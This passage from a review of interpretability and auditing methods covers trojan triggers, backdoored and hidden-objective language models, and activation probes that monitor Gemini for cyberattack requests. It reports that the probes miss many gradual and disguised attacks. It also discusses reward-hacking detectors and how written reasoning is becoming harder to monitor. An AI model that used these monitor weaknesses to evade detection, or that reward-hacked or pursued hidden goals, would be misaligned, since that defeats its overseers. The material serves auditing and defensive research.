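p* = argmax<sub>p</sub> E<sub>x</sub>[s<sub>c</sub>(x with p pasted in)]

Here E<sub>x</sub> is an average over photographs. The difference matters because the image with the highest score for "cicada" may show a cicada, and an auditor would learn nothing about forks from it. A fork pasted into a photograph of a sofa would be more informative.

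Even so, the local methods did worse. Casper and colleagues tested whether 16 saliency methods would highlight a patch in photographs that already contained one. Most did little or no better than a program that only detects edges.

These results may overstate how well the methods work, since planting a trojan usually creates a stronger association than a network would learn by accident. The list of eight options also made the task easier than a real audit, where the auditor has no such list.

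### Naming a trigger without a list

In a later competition, entrants had to name the triggers of four more object trojans without a list of options. The organisers had kept these triggers secret, and entrants could use any method to find them. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that all five entries named the first trigger, a spoon, and that two entries named all four. One of those two also set a new record on the original multiple-choice test, using an image generator trained to produce patches. Across both studies, people identified every patch and object trigger with the help of at least one method, but they could not identify the style triggers.

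Another entry, designed by Tagade and Rumbelow, was close to ordinary feature visualisation. It found three of the secret triggers and mistook a potted plant for a Christmas tree. Tagade and Rumbelow noticed that maximising a category's raw score tended to produce the category's normal features, which hid the trigger. They changed the objective to counter this, but the normal features still tended to dominate.

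The second entry to name all four, by Nicolson, used directions in activation space instead of pictures. Its method, which *TextCAVs* (2024) describes, is a variant of the concept activation vectors discussed earlier. Those need example images for every concept, whereas this version needs only the concept's name. The spoon trojan, which made the classifier answer "lawn mower", shows how a search can go from suspicion to a confirmed fault:

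1. Ask a language model for a long list of concepts.
2. Use CLIP to turn each name into a list of numbers. A linear layer, trained beforehand, converts this into a direction in the classifier's activation space.
3. Measure how fast the "lawn mower" score rises along each direction.
4. Do the same for an ordinary ImageNet classifier and subtract the results.

In an invented example, the suspect classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 to "grass" and 0.5 to "spoon", while the ordinary classifier has sensitivities of 0.8 and 0. Spoon becomes the main suspected trigger because its sensitivity differs more between the two classifiers, by 0.5 against 0.1 for grass. The suspicion still needs checking, because the direction may not represent spoons accurately. The organisers could confirm it because they had planted the trojan and measured that its trigger produced the label "lawn mower" in 24.2% of test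 cases. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could measure how often the classifier gives that label to photographs with and without spoons.

Unlike synthesis, this method depends on someone thinking of the right concept. The automatic version also needs a clean classifier for comparison, which an auditor may not have. This is often less of a problem with language models, since developers usually adapt an existing model whose earlier version is still available. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in such adapted models, including some with planted backdoors, with the same neuron in the original. They found that neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, a fault that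 testing only the model's answers could miss.

### Cues that nobody planted

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for unintended cues in ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. They split the network's activity into components using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and visualised the components. A person could then see whether a category's component showed the object itself or something that often appears with it.

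They counted a cue as harmful only if its presence alone was enough to make the classifier choose the category, so their confirmation did not rely on the pictures. If the pictures for a species of bird also show garden feeders, this might only mean that feeders appear in photographs of that bird. But if the classifier also gives the bird's label to photographs of feeders without any birds, it has a fault. In the husky study, researchers used a similar check when they pasted people into photographs of dogs.

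Neuhaus and colleagues turned the cues they found into a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, for measuring how much any ImageNet classifier relies on them. They also offer a correction that reduces this reliance without retraining. Here feature visualisation was used to suggest possible faults, the role Geirhos and colleagues recommend for it. The study shows that following up these suggestions can uncover real faults in ordinary classifiers, but it can't show how many faults the pictures missed.

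### Comparing a risk score with real outcomes

Auditors of commercial models often have no access to activations or gradients, and sometimes cannot submit their own queries. They may have only a table of past cases and their scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to use such a table if it also records what happened afterwards. Auditors train two readable models on the same cases, a student that imitates the risk score and a second model that predicts the real outcome. Differences between the two suggest where the score departs from the recorded outcomes.

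Suppose both models predict the probability that a borrower will default by adding up one curve per variable. For borrowers under 25, the student adds 15 percentage points and the outcome model adds 5. The score then seems to overstate the risk of lending to young borrowers, judging by their repayment records. The student alone could not have revealed this, because it only copies the score.

The 10-point difference is only grounds for suspicion, since at least three other things could cause it. The student may be a poor copy of the score for young borrowers, even if its overall fidelity is high. The outcomes may be unrepresentative, because a lender sees repayments only from people whose loans it approved. Or the score may use a variable that is missing from the table. For example, if the score penalises short credit histories and the table omits them, the penalty may appear in the student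 as an effect of youth.

Tan and colleagues propose a statistical test for missing variables. They applied their method to four public data sets on COMPAS scores, police stops, Chicago police records and Lending Club loans. For COMPAS, the test indicated that ProPublica's data probably lack at least one important variable that the program uses. This supports Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis, because a surrogate built without that variable could give race a role that it does not have in COMPAS. The result also limits what Tan and colleagues can conclude from their own student model.

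Confirming a fault in such a score would require access to the program, so that someone could change one variable in otherwise identical cases and see whether the score changes. The pneumonia experiment described earlier is a better example of confirmation, because the researchers knew in advance where the steps in the student's curves should be.

Outside auditors have another reason for caution: a model's owner can make some explanations misleading while leaving its ordinary behaviour unchanged.

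### Probes as alarms

A probe can check every request for signs of misuse while a model is in use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when users ask Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every request could double the cost of a service. A probe reuses activations that the first model computes anyway, and their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

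A probe can serve as an alarm without all four of the claims that this kind of research might support. The information has to be decodable and the probe has to work on new inputs, but the model need not use what the probe reads. Getting the probe to work on new inputs was difficult because the attacks in the training data were mostly short, while Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens. Training on prompts of that length cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

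The simplest linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose it flags any input that averages above 0, a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and every harmless token scores −1. If 50 harmless tokens follow the request, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags the input. If 900,000 follow it, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request.

The probe that the researchers selected for further tests instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

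score = max<sub>t</sub> (Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub>), with j running from t − 9 to t

A small network computes each token's score v<sub>j</sub> and weight α<sub>j</sub> from the activations. In the example, the highest run averages 4 no matter how much harmless text surrounds it.

Keeping the maximum creates the opposite risk, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a false alarm. If one harmless run in a million exceeds the threshold, and the runs are independent, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

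The table compares the selected probe with two linear probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read and judged each request. The second linear probe uses the highest value of a running average. The false-alarm column covers ordinary requests, and the other columns give the share of attacks each monitor missed.

| Monitor | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, gradual | Missed, disguised |
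|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe does fairly well on short prompts but misses nearly every long attack. The running-average probe catches these attacks, but it also raises false alarms on more than one in eight long harmless prompts and on 75% of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe largely solves the problem of length without as many false alarms.

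The selected probe performs much worse on other unfamiliar inputs, such as gradual and disguised attacks. In gradual attacks, a conversation starts harmlessly and becomes malicious over several turns. For disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as part of a story, and an automatic check confirmed that the model's response was still harmful. The probe missed 42.5% of these, but only 2.4% of attacks that used known tricks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

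They also combined the two kinds of monitor. The probe classifies the clear cases, and a language model checks only the requests with uncertain probe scores. The combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

Other developers want similar probes to monitor the model's own behaviour. In reward hacking, a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing its task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this cheating and describes probes that detect it in real time. As with attacks on Gemini, the practical value of these probes depends on whether they recognise forms of cheating that were not in their training data.

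### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and consider a probe that detects 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 95. The other 99,900 are harmless and cause 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

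In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are correct = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Even a probe that caught all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%. This is why Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests by far the most weight when they set their probes' thresholds. At the selected probe's error rates on short prompts, about 12% of alarms would be correct if 1 request in 1,000 were an attack.

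A probe with these figures is still useful for choosing which requests to check further. It narrows 100,000 requests to 1,094, of which nearly one in eleven is harmful. If a second monitor reads only those 1,094, detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 86 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Roughly 90% of its alarms are then correct, but the two stages together miss about 14 of the original 100 harmful requests.

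That calculation optimistically assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. Both may wrongly flag the same harmless questions, such as a student asking how a famous data breach happened. On short questions of this kind, the selected probe raised a false alarm 6.7% of the time and Flash 14.1% of the time. If both flagged largely the same questions, the second monitor would remove few of the first one's false alarms.

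Audits with synthesised pictures face the same problem, but the trojan studies lack the data needed for the calculation. All their participants examined networks with planted faults, so the results do not show how often pictures from a sound network would lead people to suspect a fault.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can raise an alarm only about a property that someone chose in advance. Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so an auditor can read them without knowing what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ(z) of the original activation. Training adjusts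 both copies to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of a short list of dictionary entries. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The reconstruction objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The text stays readable mainly because the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalise large departures from that style.

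The researchers used the tool to investigate a fault in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In four more conversations, where the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it.

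This led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. The training data therefore contained examples of the same behaviour the model later showed. These malformed examples are independent evidence of a fault, because anyone can read them without relying on the tool.

Such checks are necessary because the descriptions often contain false details. A description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about what the model suspects are harder to check. The tool sometimes indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested when Claude had not said so, and no record exists of whether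 it did. The researchers could only show that such descriptions became rarer when they made the test more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected something real.

Planted faults provide a firmer test here too. Anthropic had a team train a language model with a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. After exploring it freely, they received one of the 52 unusual behaviours it had learned and had to explain the root cause. In a later test of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to AI agents. Agents with the text tool found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data that produced the fault.

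Developers want such tools partly because the main alternative, reading the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many new ones are poorly understood.

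Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly because written reasoning may become less informative. If such a monitor relied on a tool that turns activations into text, false details would be harder to catch than in an investigation. In the Russian case, the researchers had time to change the prompt, compare five conversations and search the training data before they believed what the descriptions suggested. A monitor that has to decide whether to block a request has no time for such checks, so a false detail can cause a false alarm or hide a real problem.

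## What have these methods contributed to science?

Scientists train neural networks on data they do not fully understand, such as recordings from brains or measurements of molecules. Studying such a network can recover something scientists already knew, which is a check on the method. It can also show how the network itself works, or lead to something new about brains, chess or molecules. A new claim about the world needs evidence from outside the network, because the network may not accurately represent what it was trained on.

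### Pictures that excite real neurons

Feature visualisation uses the gradient of a unit's activation, which nobody can compute for a living neuron. Neuroscientists therefore train a network to predict the neuron's responses, optimise an image on the network and show the image to the animal. This last step tests the image independently of the network, because an image that exploits an error in the network should fail to excite the neuron.

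Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, applied this to V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, in macaque monkeys. Their images pushed the activity of chosen neural sites beyond naturally occurring levels. The researchers could also control sites in a population separately, though imperfectly.

In the same year, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, ran a similar experiment on the primary visual cortex, or V1, of five awake mice:

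1. On the first day, they showed a mouse 5,000 photographs once and another 100 photographs ten times each, while recording from more than 2,000 neurons.
2. Overnight, they trained a network to predict every neuron's response. They then picked 150 neurons that responded reliably and that the network predicted reasonably well, and used gradient ascent to find the best image for each.
3. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same neurons, along with comparison images.

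The network's predictions for the new images had an average correlation of 0.68 with the real responses. The table compares the optimised images with four alternatives. The first is the best image according to a purely linear model of the neuron. The second is the best Gabor pattern, a blurred patch of stripes that is the textbook ideal image for V1. The third is the most exciting patch from 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same size and position, and the fourth is the whole photograph it came from.

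| Alternative | Neurons tested | Optimised image did better | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's best image | 750 | 569 (76%) | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 (87%) | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 (76%) | 52 | 11 |
| Best photograph, whole | 150 | 102 (68%) | 62 | 11 |

Recordings from mouse V1 support the new finding that many neurons there respond more strongly to sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes than to the stripes that textbooks describe. If these neurons only computed a weighted sum of the pixels, the linear model's best image would have excited them just as much. It is less certain how common these preferences are, because the researchers tested only neurons that their models predicted reasonably well.

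The advantage of optimised images over photographs depends partly on how many photographs one searches. On average, only two of the 5,000 photographs (0.04%) each produced more than three quarters of the response to the optimised image, and a larger collection might contain better ones. The best patches also closely resembled the optimised images, so synthesising images and searching real ones gave similar results.

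The optimised images were still a poor summary of the neurons' overall responses. When Walker and colleagues used each image as a set of weights to predict its neuron's responses, the predictions were worse than with the linear model's image. As with artificial units, the image that excites a neuron most does not determine how it responds to other images.

Later work looked at more than one image per neuron. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a model to find varied images that should all excite a neuron strongly, then tested them in living mice. As a control, the researchers randomly altered the neuron's best image. These control images were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the varied ones were, yet they produced only 55% as much activity. The model had therefore correctly predicted which changes the neuron tolerates. *Dual-feature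 selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used models of macaque V1 and V4 neurons to synthesise the images that should excite each neuron least.

### Testing the images on people

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a great many neurons.

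*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes an early test of this kind in people. The researchers used models of three brain regions to select photographs from a set of 72,000 and to synthesise new images. The scans matched the intended patterns of activity well. But the generator that made the synthetic images was trained on natural pictures, so some of what they show may come from the generator.

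In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) ran film clips through the image classifier Inception V3, collected about 78,000 activations per frame and used ridge regression to predict the response of every voxel. They then optimised images for five regions without a generator, using the Fourier method and random transformations.

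Two people saw the images in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. In the first person, the difference was significant for three regions, which respond most to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. In the second, it was significant only for the face region. The researchers also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed these images to four others. For these images, the difference was significant in the face and body regions and in V3, an early visual area.

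These results mostly reproduce what neuroscientists already knew, and brain scans provide outside evidence for them. The scans show that images made for the face region activate it selectively, and suggest the same for images made for most of the other regions. The results do not show that a synthesised face excites the face region more than a photograph of a face does.

The same method also produced two suggestions about less familiar parts of the brain. Images for one patch of the parietal lobe looked like scenes, which fits an area another team had recently discovered. Images for a second patch, just behind a known scene region, looked like upright bodies. Shinkle and Lescroart describe the second result as new and say it needs an experiment to confirm it.

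### A face from a simulated brain

A good enough model of the whole brain would let researchers try out experiments without a scanner. D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) present TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text, in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. They trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. In the dataset with the clearest signal, its predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, twice the figure for a typical member of the group.

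They also repeated classic experiments on the model. When they showed it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, it predicted activity in the brain regions known to respond most strongly to each, and its maps resembled real scans from the same experiments.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, went in the opposite direction and asked which images the model's regions prefer. For each of seven regions, they started from five random images and maximised

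average predicted activity in the region − average predicted activity elsewhere

with a small penalty to discourage fine texture. The second term matters because the model's predictions for nearby regions are correlated, so an image can otherwise score well by exciting many regions at once.

Images for the face region contained eyes, noses and mouths. From V1 to V4, the patterns became larger and more organised, as neuroscientists would expect. Images for the motion area were still, but contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Images for the place region contained only straight lines, which the researchers would not call scenes.

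Bladon and Bent did not show the images to anyone in a scanner, so their results are about TRIBE v2. The model predicted a response of 0.339 to the best face image and 0.080 to a photograph of a real face. The mouse and monkey experiments make it plausible that a synthetic image could produce a stronger response than a photograph, but here the difference may come from a quirk of the model. The comparison also used only one photograph. One of the five faces in the published grid is a replacement, which the researchers chose because it was the clearest face their program had ever produced.

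Still images also differ from the videos TRIBE v2 was trained on. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) points out that a video made by repeating one picture lacks the natural motion present in all of the model's training videos.

A later paper, *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026), shows why recovering a few known preferences does not make the model a reliable substitute for a brain. Strawa looked in the model for other well-established features of real brains. The early visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, with each half of the brain responding to the opposite side, and the auditory cortex contains a similar map of sound frequencies. To check that the analysis could find such maps, Strawa first ran it on an artificial stand-in that contained them by design.

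| What the test looked for | Measure | Stand-in with planted maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the opposite side of the visual field | Effect size | 2.73 | 0.05 |
| Map of directions in the visual field | Correlation with human map | 0.997 | −0.02 |
| Map of sound frequencies | Spread of preferred frequencies, in octaves | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Response to motion in the motion area | Effect size | 3.95 | 4.31 |

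TRIBE v2 located motion accurately. Of the 1% of points on the cortex that responded most to motion, 22% lay in the motion area, which covers only 0.42% of the cortex. But the model had no map of directions in the visual field and no map of sound frequencies.

The visual map is missing because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole picture before it predicts brain activity, which discards their position. The model does not average sound frequencies in this way, so the lack of a frequency map is harder to explain. Strawa suggests that it may reflect the training sounds, which were mostly speech and films.

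A researcher who relied on TRIBE v2 alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the visual cortex has no map of the visual field. Shinkle and Lescroart's images do not have this problem, because their model kept information about position. Their images for voxels in V2, another early area, had high-contrast patches in the expected part of the visual field.

### When AlphaZero learned human chess concepts

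AlphaZero is a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and predicts the result, and a search explores possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to test whether the network had developed human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game.

The researchers defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to every chess position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with handwritten formulas for features such as threats, king safety and the value of the pieces. They also wrote 116 concepts of their own.

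For each concept, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, at many points during a training run of a million steps. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. As two of the controls discussed earlier, they also trained probes on the raw input and on the network at step zero, when its weights were random.

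Both controls did poorly on many human concepts. Linear probes on AlphaZero also did poorly on these concepts until about step 32,000, roughly 3% of the way through training, after which their accuracy rose quickly. Accuracy also rose from block to block through about the first ten blocks of the network, then levelled off.

Some of the concepts later became harder to decode. After about 100,000 training steps, probes on the later layers became worse at predicting Stockfish's value for the pieces. Probes also predicted Stockfish's score for threats less accurately as AlphaZero grew stronger. A strong player may have little use for a handwritten formula, so a drop in probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that the network has lost knowledge.

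The probes' mistakes were also informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of them, the probe predicted a much higher score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The network may already have been taking the capture into account, while Stockfish's formula scored the board as it stood.

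These findings describe AlphaZero and add nothing to what people know about chess. The researchers also note that methods like theirs show correlation, not causation, so AlphaZero may not use these concepts to choose its moves.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Like probing, the method looks for directions in the network's activations, but it needs no labels.

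Instead of labels, it uses AlphaZero's own preferences. When AlphaZero searches, it compares its preferred continuation with worse ones. The method looks for a list of weights v such that

v · (activations in the preferred line) > v · (activations in a worse line)

at every step of the two lines. Among the lists that satisfy this, it picks the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

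Suppose a layer has two units. The activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 0) in the preferred line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 3) in the worse one. The weights (1, 0) give the preferred line a higher score at both steps, 3 against 1 and 4 against 2, so the first unit alone separates the lines. Whatever that unit represents may be the reason for the plan. With so few comparisons, many other weights would also separate the lines, so the researchers compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different moves.

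They then filtered the candidates in two ways. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed another AI agent positions that illustrated it and checked whether the agent improved faster on similar positions. Random directions gave no improvement. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They had chosen two late layers for the search because, in a comparison based on 17,184 positions, AlphaZero's games varied along more directions there than grandmasters' games did.

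In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others based on the same concepts, and then tried new ones. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new positions than in the first set, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of the study. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

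The players' improvement is better outside evidence than a probe can give, because they learned something from the network's activations without ever seeing them. But the study only compared four players' scores before and after, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable standard only because AlphaZero plays better than any person.

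It is harder to say exactly what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues found that most of the concepts are hard to describe briefly, and they summarise the one above roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They think AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. The study supports the claim that the network contained chess knowledge new to experts, but that knowledge takes the form of a set of examples instead of an explicit rule.

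### From a network's messages to a force law

Physicists usually want a rule they can write down, preferably a short equation. Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits the data, without assuming its form. It becomes a kind of distillation when the data come from a trained network. The student is then an equation, and the teacher can be the whole network or one part of it.

Cranmer and colleagues showed in 2020 how this could recover a force law. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe the approach and build on it. Suppose we have recordings of many particles that attract or repel one another, but do not know the force between them. The teacher is a graph network, which treats each particle as a node and each pair of particles as a link. It predicts the acceleration of particle i as

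acceleration<sub>i</sub> = a(Σ<sub>j</sub> b(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>))

Here x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> describe two particles, for example by their positions and masses. The small network b computes a message for each pair, and the small network a turns the sum of the messages into an acceleration. In physics, the forces on a particle also add up and determine its acceleration, so the messages can play the role of forces. The procedure is as follows:

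1. Train the graph network to predict the accelerations.
2. During training, limit each message to as few numbers as possible. On a flat surface a force has two components, so two numbers are enough.
3. Run the trained network on many pairs of particles and record the inputs and outputs of b.
4. Use symbolic regression to find an equation that turns those inputs into those outputs.
5. Compare the equation with the known law, or test it on new data if no law is known.

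For the fourth step, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer use the program PySR, which searches for equations by a kind of artificial evolution. It starts with many candidate equations, changes them at random, combines parts of different ones, simplifies them and adjusts their constants. For each level of complexity, it keeps the equation that fits best. Complexity is the number of symbols in the equation, counting each variable, constant and operation.

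Suppose the messages are 4, 1 and 0.25 for particles at distances r of 1, 2 and 4. The table shows the best equation of each of three forms.

| Equation | Complexity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 1 | 2.63 |
| 3.48/r | 3 | 0.40 |
| 4/(r × r) | 5 | 0 |

The third equation fits exactly, so a longer one would not fit better. In it, the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, as it is for gravity.

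The graph network makes this search much easier. Suppose there are a million candidate equations for a and a million for b. Someone who fitted the accelerations directly would have to consider all million million combinations. Because the graph network has already separated the two parts, researchers can search for each equation separately and consider only two million candidates.

However, the messages need not equal the forces. If F<sub>x</sub> and F<sub>y</sub> are the two components of a force, the messages might be F<sub>x</sub> + F<sub>y</sub> and F<sub>x</sub> − F<sub>y</sub>. The predictions would be just as good, because the network a can recover F<sub>x</sub> as half their sum. Researchers have to allow for such mixtures when comparing an equation with a known law.

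Tan, Soubki and Cranmer report that the 2020 work recovered known force laws in this way. It also produced a previously unknown formula for how much denser than average a clump of dark matter is, which outperformed formulas designed by hand. Because it fits the data well, the formula is a result about dark matter and not only about the network. But it is empirical, so it describes a pattern without explaining it from more basic physics.

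A model can predict accurately without having learned a general law. In a 2025 study that Tan, Soubki and Cranmer discuss, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the motion of planets. The predictions were accurate, but symbolic regression gave different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's law of gravitation. This finding about how a model works would have been easy to miss from the predictions alone. It also suggests that the graph network's structure was important to the earlier success.

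### Known equations recovered by SymTorch

SymTorch is software that applies symbolic regression to any chosen part of a network. Its creators tested it on several problems with known answers.

In the first, graph networks learned from particles that interacted through one of four forces: the force between electric charges, a spring force, and two kinds of repulsion that weaken with distance. SymTorch recovered the correct equation for each. The researchers no longer had to specify how many numbers a message needed, because their method removed unnecessary ones during training.

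In the second experiment, networks learned how heat spreads, how a wave travels and how a damped spring moves, each from only ten data points. SymTorch recovered the exact solution in each case. However, training also penalised the networks for violating the equation that governs each system. The experiment therefore shows that distillation can find the solution to a known equation, but not that it could have found the equation itself.

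The third used the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic behaviour, in which small errors grow quickly. A network learned from a single simulated path. The distilled equations differed from the true ones, partly because the network had learned its own coordinates, but they traced the same two-lobed shape. The network predicted the training path better than the distilled equations did, but the equations had a much lower average error over 200 new paths.

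The equations therefore described the system better than the network did, although they copied the network imperfectly. The researchers suggest that the network had overfitted its single path and learned piecemeal rules that did not generalise. Approximating the network with a short equation seems to have removed some of those rules.

All three experiments recovered things that scientists already knew. This makes the results easy to check, but they provide little evidence of how often the method would succeed on a problem where nobody knows the answer.

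### New hypotheses about materials and molecules

In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) applied a similar method to problems where scientists have data but no complete theory. A graph is a natural way to describe a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Their program searches for a good graph network design, trains the network, replaces each part with equations, and removes terms until a short formula remains.

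One dataset gives the hydration energy of 642 small molecules, a measure of how readily each passes from gas into water. The formula recovered the familiar rule that polar groups, such as those containing oxygen, make this easier. It also suggested a more specific rule, since one of its terms adds up only the most polar feature around each atom.

Suppose a molecule has two separate neighbourhoods with scores of 3 and 0, for a total of 3. Adding a group with a score of 2 to the first leaves the total unchanged, because only the highest score in each neighbourhood counts, but adding it to the second raises the total to 5. The formula therefore suggests that chemists who want a large molecule to dissolve should spread out its polar groups.

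Another dataset covers the band gap of caesium lead iodide, a solar cell material. The band gap determines what light the material can absorb. The formula recovered a known link between the band gap and the length of the lead-iodine bonds. It also depended on the most extreme places in the crystal rather than on averages across it. Earlier research had found that the largest bond angle in similar materials predicts the band gap, so the idea that extremes matter is not entirely new.

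A third dataset covers the energy with which complicated molecules stick to metal surfaces, which matters for industrial catalysts. The distilled model's RMSE rose from 0.21 to 0.66 electronvolts when the researchers reduced it to two main terms. Symbolic regression without a graph network reached 0.69, so the shortened formula lost most of the accuracy gained by using the network. For hydration, the errors were also close, at 1.81 kilocalories per mole with the graph network and 1.87 without.

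Yao and colleagues rightly call their new relationships testable hypotheses. The formulas fit existing data, but the team made no molecules or materials to test the formulas' implications.

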